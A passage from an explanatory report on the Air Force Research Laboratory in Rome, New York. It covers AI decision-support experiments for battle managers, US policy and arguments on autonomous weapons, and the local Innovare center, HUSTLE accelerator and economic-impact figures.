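Claude was more cautious than the official account and said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone calls the errors hallucinations, a term that usually means invented facts, but Claude's only example was that software might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. That is a failure to consider a relevant factor, which is probably easier to fix than invention. The third experiment, in December, put more emphasis on weather.

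The organisers also wanted to work out what role people should have. Usually, a human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the series, used the terms differently in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. For Ohlund, a person in the loop helps create the decision, while a person on the loop receives recommendations the computer has already sorted and ranked, then makes "some final decisions". Officials who promise to keep a human in the loop may therefore mean different things by it.

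### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

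The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not clearly define "appropriate". It also sets up testing and a review by senior officials. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 update added a working group to oversee the process and a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

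In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This claim goes further than the written rule. If a weapon selects its own targets after launch, nobody approves each attack, so the human judgment has to come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to use the weapon.

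In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in February Hegseth directed the department to designate it a supply chain risk. Human Rights Watch argues in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the January memo also "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. But Liang, writing in the summer, still treats the requirement as part of the directive, so it probably survived.

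On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for standard methods of testing and verifying AI for national security. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated version.

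Congress may write some of these rules into law. The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons keep records of how they select targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

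The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' drone programmes. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). UN member states were to decide in November 2026 whether to move towards a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The philanthropic group Lex International named the United States among the main opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

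It is unclear how much of this applies to Rome's work. Air RAID would recommend a weapon and leave the decision to a battle manager, so it does not seem to meet the directive's definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should cover any software that can select targets and direct an attack without a person, whether or not it is inside a weapon. A2M2 could come closer to that description, depending on which tasks the Air Force let the aircraft reassign among themselves.

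### The arguments over military AI

The case for military AI rests largely on speed and on protecting people. A crew that needs 16 minutes to choose a weapon may lose the base it is defending before it has decided. Uncrewed aircraft also keep pilots out of danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS. Jamming strengthens the case, because most drones become useless when they lose contact with their operators. Another argument is that waiting indefinitely carries its own risk, because Russia is already fielding autonomous drones and learning from them.

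This argument seems strongest for missile defence, where people may have only seconds to respond. It is weaker for planned attacks on buildings, where there is often time to check and a mistake can kill bystanders. It also fits poorly with the assurance that people will still decide. CSIS, which supports faster adoption, expects targeting software to operate without a human in the loop "soon".

Critics doubt that human approval means much under pressure, and the DASH figures help to show why. If a crew receives ten options after eight seconds and spends one minute checking each, the whole process takes a little over ten minutes, compared with 16 without the software. That is useful, but far short of the advertised 120-fold increase in speed. To get most of that increase, the crew would have to check only one or two options, or approve the computer's first choice after a glance.

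Careful approval may also fail if the information behind a recommendation is wrong. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS does not report that AI caused the error. But an officer who sees only a target's label and a ranked list of weapons is unlikely to notice such a mistake, whether a person or an AI compiled the list.

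Some evidence supports the other side. People noticed the bad recommendations in DASH, though they were not in combat. Operators can also trust machines too little. In an earlier DARPA test, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. Researchers could settle the matter by inserting known bad options into the software's recommendations and counting how many the crews approve. The public accounts of the second DASH experiment do not include such a figure.

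A separate objection concerns responsibility. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy fuel tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a radio link, failed to clear a building, and exploded near people who were sheltering. A war crimes prosecution is difficult because the operators had chosen a type of target and did not intend those deaths. Some lawyers reply that whoever launches a weapon is already responsible for taking precautions. This argument works reasonably well when a commander could have foreseen the danger, but less well when the weapon behaves in ways that even its designers did not expect.

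Castellanos-Jankiewicz and Human Rights Watch write about weapons that attack on their own. Both address governments and arms makers more than research laboratories, and their arguments apply only partly to software that advises a battle manager.

Others would allow these systems after stronger testing. Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June about the risk that a hurried new directive "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". The best reason for his position is that a fault in a targeting model is present in every aircraft that carries it, while a badly trained pilot endangers only one. An enemy who finds the fault can exploit it in all of those aircraft.

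Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to make human judgment a legal requirement. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota says new technology may make any policy outdated within six months.

Test results can go out of date even faster. The Rome laboratory wants to be able to retrain an AI model during a mission, but every retrained model is in effect a new one, and there would be no time for 300 more flights. The laboratory could run 300 simulated trials within minutes, but the results would be reliable only to the extent that the simulation resembled the battlefield that day.

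## The Innovare Advancement Center and the local technology economy

Many of the people the Rome laboratory wants to work with, including students, foreign scientists and the founders of small companies, cannot easily enter a secure Air Force site. Laboratory staff can work with them next door at the Innovare Advancement Center, an unclassified building that hosted the Trusted AI contest. State and local governments helped pay for Innovare because they hoped the research would also bring companies and jobs to an area that had lost its air base.

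### An open building beside a secure laboratory

In *AFRL opens state-of-the-art Extreme Computing facility* (Denofio, 2023), Karen Roth, the Information Directorate's chief engineer, explains that researchers can do basic work at Innovare, then move it to similar laboratories on the secure site for classified development, and that work can also move in the other direction.

Suppose a professor and her students write a program at Innovare that finds vehicles in public satellite photographs. The laboratory's engineers can then retrain it on classified drone video. The students need no security clearance, and they never learn which vehicles the Air Force is looking for or how often the program misses them. But this means they can't help fix those misses, and they have worked on an easier version of the problem, perhaps one without camouflage.

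When Binghamton University became a partner, Jacqueline Izzo, then Rome's mayor, said Innovare was meant to bring academics and AFRL staff together and help new businesses grow in the surrounding business park.

Innovare opened in 2021. According to Oneida County's *Innovare Advancement*, it has 150,000 square feet of space and an auditorium for more than 250 people. It cost $12 million, and the county, which owns the building, paid half. That is only $80 a square foot, so the partners probably converted an existing building. The partners include AFRL, New York State, the City of Rome and the State University of New York. The Griffiss Institute, a nonprofit that the state formed in 2002 to help bring the laboratory's technology into wider use, manages Innovare for the county.

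### AI, quantum research and drones

Innovare's main AI laboratory studies neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain. A conventional chip usually repeats all of a neural network's calculations for every video frame, even if nothing has moved. In a typical neuromorphic chip, each unit sends a signal only when its input is strong enough, so processing video of an empty road takes little power. Such chips could suit a small drone, although they are harder to program.

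A second laboratory does basic quantum research. Griffiss Institute's *Innovare Dedicates New Quantum Computing Lab in Rome* describes it as a place for AFRL scientists to work with universities and companies from other countries. Much of Rome's quantum research concerns networks that distribute entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measurements more closely correlated than classical physics allows. Users can detect an eavesdropper who measures the particles, because measuring them disturbs the link.

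Distance is a serious obstacle because even good optical fibre loses about 0.2 decibels of light per kilometre. Only about one photon in 100 survives a 100-kilometre trip, and one in 10,000 survives 200 kilometres. Ordinary networks boost the signal by copying it, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Researchers are working on devices that would pass entanglement along in shorter steps.

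Innovare also houses New York's drone test site and SKYDOME, an indoor arena where companies can fly drones without worrying about weather or air traffic. WIBX's *Cutting Edge Technology Research Comes To Rome With Opening Of Innovare* lists a 50-mile drone corridor as part of the $12 million facility. This seems to be a mistake, since the regional business newspaper CNYBJ had earlier reported that the state committed $35 million to the corridor, which runs between Rome and Syracuse.

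AFRL's Extreme Computing Facility, which opened on the secure site in August 2023, covers some of the same subjects as Innovare. It cost $7.5 million and has two laboratories for quantum research and two for neuromorphic computing. Both facilities do basic research, but they differ mainly in who can enter, and therefore in whether the work can continue into classified projects.

In late October 2026 the quantum computing company IonQ announced a $7.5 million award to continue its work at the facility. The award covers the second phase of a $21.1 million contract from January 2025, according to *AFRL Takes Steps to Push Quantum Tech to the Field* (South, 2026). IonQ will develop optical equipment, other hardware, and software for a research network. Donald Telesca, who heads AFRL's quantum branch, called this phase a "critical steppingstone" towards a network with several nodes. AFRL, which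 has studied quantum networking and computing for about a decade, does not intend to use this system in military operations.

### The HUSTLE accelerator

HUSTLE is a training programme of about 12 weeks for young companies whose products have both military and civilian uses. The Griffiss Institute runs it with money from the state's development agency and the utility company National Grid, and additional support from AFRL. Founders work with the laboratory's engineers, learn how the Pentagon buys technology, and compete for funding at the end.

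For the round that ended on 30 April 2026, the Air Force chose two problems: how to use AI to help people make command-and-control decisions, and how to command autonomous systems that use AI. Air RAID and A2M2 address broadly the same problems. Griffiss Institute's *$550,000 Awarded to Advance Air Force Command and Control* (2026) lists the five companies that completed the round.

| Company | Home | Product | Award |
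|---|---|---|---|
| AugSense | Aurora, Colorado | Sensors with AI that analyses data on the spot | $155,000 |
| Vigilare AI | Syracuse, New York | AI that guides drone operations | $150,000 |
| QuantumAstra | Frisco, Texas | Compact quantum sensors for navigation | $125,000 |
| Archangel Response | Syracuse, New York | Decision support when communications are poor | $75,000 |
| Full Spectrum Research | Taberg, New York | Secure AI hardware for command and control | $45,000 |

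These are small sums for defence research. The largest would pay for perhaps one engineer for a year, and most awards in the laboratory's command-and-control programme start at $200,000. A company may gain more from meeting the laboratory's engineers than from the prize. QuantumAstra's sensors do not obviously address either problem, but they could help a drone navigate when an enemy jams its satellite signals.

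The two companies from outside New York received $280,000, just over half the money. The Syracuse companies received $225,000, and Full Spectrum Research, from near Rome, 8 per cent of the total.

In return, each company committed to having a presence in New York State for at least a year. The institute did not define "presence" in its announcement, so it could mean a team of engineers, a rented desk at Innovare, or presumably an office in Manhattan. The three companies that were already in New York had to do little to meet the condition.

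HUSTLE has supported 37 companies since 2022, but there seems to be no public count of how many remain in the area. The Griffiss Institute reports only that "several" established operations in Rome. In August 2023 its staff announced that eight companies had completed that summer's round and that five new companies were coming to the Mohawk Valley. The founder of one participant, Paterson Aerospace, told the institute that he wanted to find a place for his company in Rome. The institute's *Innovare Advancement Center* now lists six residents, including Paterson Aerospace, which seems to be the only HUSTLE graduate among them.

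Other graduates may have offices elsewhere in the area. Counting this year's three New York companies, at least four are in central New York, but those three did not have to move there. A list of all 37 with their current addresses and local staff numbers would show whether the programme is working.

### Guard units, universities and contractors

The laboratory also works with two New York Air National Guard units in Syracuse. The 152nd Air Operations Group supports the command centre for US air operations in Europe and Africa, and lends its operators to the laboratory's research on AI for command and control. Its commander, Colonel Kevin St. John, told CNYBJ that developers too often get advice from operators through "sporadic or ad hoc exchanges". Regular contact could help developers catch some errors early, since an experienced operator would probably notice that a program had ignored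 cloud cover when recommending an infrared weapon, as in the DASH example.

The 174th Attack Wing flies the MQ-9 Reaper, the drone that carried Agile Condor. In September 2023, 51 Reaper crews from 36 squadrons came to Syracuse to train and compare problems. Laboratory leaders visited the wing the following month to discuss what the crews needed, according to *AFRL works to advance C2 capabilities for NYANG* (DeNofio, 2023). The laboratory and the wing planned to test software together on an Air Force cloud service.

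Binghamton University and the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) have joined a partnership called the Innovare Alliance. According to the Griffiss Institute, RIT was the first private university to join. The institute arranged 228 partnerships for the laboratory in fiscal year 2024, with 130 companies and 98 universities. It apparently counted each organisation once, regardless of project size. Most of the universities must be outside the Mohawk Valley.

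Assured Information Security (AIS), a local cybersecurity contractor, is part of a team working with the laboratory on an autonomous battle-management network. In 2025 it also won an Air Force cybersecurity contract worth up to $300 million. *Can Rome Labs innovate a defense*, an undated newspaper article from the Griffiss Institute, reports that Lockheed Martin and SRC had offices near the laboratory and that other companies had moved there to use its tools and expertise.

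### What the economic-impact figures measure

The Information Directorate's own comptroller used records of contracts, purchases, utilities and pay to calculate that the laboratory had an economic impact of $599 million on five counties around Utica and Syracuse in fiscal year 2024. CNYBJ's *Air Force’s Rome Lab generated nearly $600 million economic impact* gives the main components.

| Component | Amount |
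|---|---|
| Contracts and other spending in the five counties | $318 million |
| Pay of 843 military and civilian employees | $130 million |
| Estimated pay of 487 local contractors | $78 million |
| Estimated value of 1,442 indirect jobs | $87 million |

These add up to $613 million. Almost 93 per cent of the employees live in the five counties, and counting only that share of all the pay brings the total to about $598 million. This is probably how the comptroller reached the published figure.

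The impact figure is therefore mostly federal money spent locally. Some of that money may be counted twice, because contracts in the first row could include pay that also appears in the third. The figure also does not show whether local companies have customers outside the military, which would be better evidence that the local technology economy could survive cuts to the laboratory.

The laboratory spent $318 million locally that year, about a fifth of its total funding of more than $1.6 billion. Much of the rest presumably went to companies and universities elsewhere, since the laboratory manages contracts across the country.

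The impact figure rose by 53 per cent between 2017 and 2024, while the number of workers rose by about 10 per cent, to 1,330. Inflation explains roughly half of the increase in the impact figure. In 2017 the figure was $392 million and the laboratory had 1,204 workers, including on-site contractors, according to CNYBJ. By 2020 AFRL was reporting a figure of $501 million.

The laboratory accounts for about 2,800 direct and indirect jobs in five counties with more than 900,000 people. It matters much more to Rome, but it has not reversed the city's decline. Rome had 51,646 residents in 1960 and an estimated 32,415 in 2016, according to CNYBJ, and its population has changed little since.

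In a separate estimate, Griffiss Institute (2025) put its own impact at $15.4 million and 164 direct and indirect jobs in fiscal year 2024. The study was not independent. Four Hamilton College students did it, with the institute's chief executive, Heather Hage, as their mentor and an economics professor as a supervisor. Hage told the Daily Sentinel that the students had full access to the accounts and chose their own methods (*Economic study highlights work of Griffiss Institute in Rome*, 2025).

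The students found that each dollar the institute spent on labour produced $1.33 for the area. Economists often calculate such figures by tracking money as people spend it again. If every recipient spends a quarter of the money locally, one dollar produces 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 and so on, which approaches $1.33. Most of the initial money was federal, as federal sources paid for 96 per cent of the institute's activities that year.

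### Dependence on the Pentagon and Congress

Besides the laboratory, Rome has another large Pentagon employer, the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which handles military pay and accounts and has more than 1,100 staff there. In 2025 the office lost workers and could not replace them because of a federal hiring freeze, according to the Office of Rep. Mannion. Members of Congress warned the Pentagon that this would cripple a significant part of the office's workforce.

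Government shutdowns are another risk. Montalbano (2025) reported in *AFRL operating with skeleton crew during government shutdown* that the shutdown that autumn kept about 80 per cent of the civilians at AFRL and the Air Force's innovation office at home. That figure is national, but Rome is exposed to the same kind of interruption because it relies on government scientists and contracts.

Rome also relies on its members of Congress to add money to the president's budget. In December 2025 Senators Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand announced that the annual defence policy bill authorised $224.5 million for the laboratory, $37.5 million more than the president had requested. Their additions included $10 million for a quantum networking testbed and $5 million for the battle-management project involving AIS, according to *Schumer, Gillibrand Secure $224.5 Million Authorization For Rome Air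 Force Research Lab* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2025).

An authorisation permits spending, but a separate appropriations bill has to provide the money. In January 2026 Representative Elise Stefanik announced $329.8 million for the laboratory through the appropriations process. Griffiss Institute's *Stefanik Delivers More Than $541 Million in Defense Wins for Upstate NY* (2026) lists $5 million for the quantum testbed (half the authorised amount), $9 million for the battle-management project, and $12.5 million for quantum computing at the institute.

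These politicians have an obvious reason to take credit, and some of the money might have come without them. They come from both parties, which gives Rome some protection when control of Congress changes. But the additions have to be won again every year, which makes it hard to hire permanent staff.

Local officials see federal support as something the area's strengths have earned. Oneida County Executive Anthony Picente called the laboratory and the institute "major economic drivers for our region" when he welcomed the 2026 funding. Steven DiMeo, then president of the development agency Mohawk Valley EDGE, had earlier called the conversion of the air base "a huge success" and told CNYBJ that the business park was short of space.

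DiMeo's point is fair for the park as a whole. In 2025 his former agency was promoting a $1.2 billion Chobani yogurt plant there, according to CNYBJ's *2025 Revitalize Mohawk Valley* (2025). The plant should make the area less dependent on the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence that the laboratory has built a technology economy. The public figures better support the smaller claim that the laboratory sustains a group of defence contractors and attracts some new companies.

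Hage told the Daily Sentinel that about 90 per cent of the institute's funding is federal. She plans to raise more from donors and work with more local organisations. The institute's 2026 charity golf tournament raised just over $32,000.
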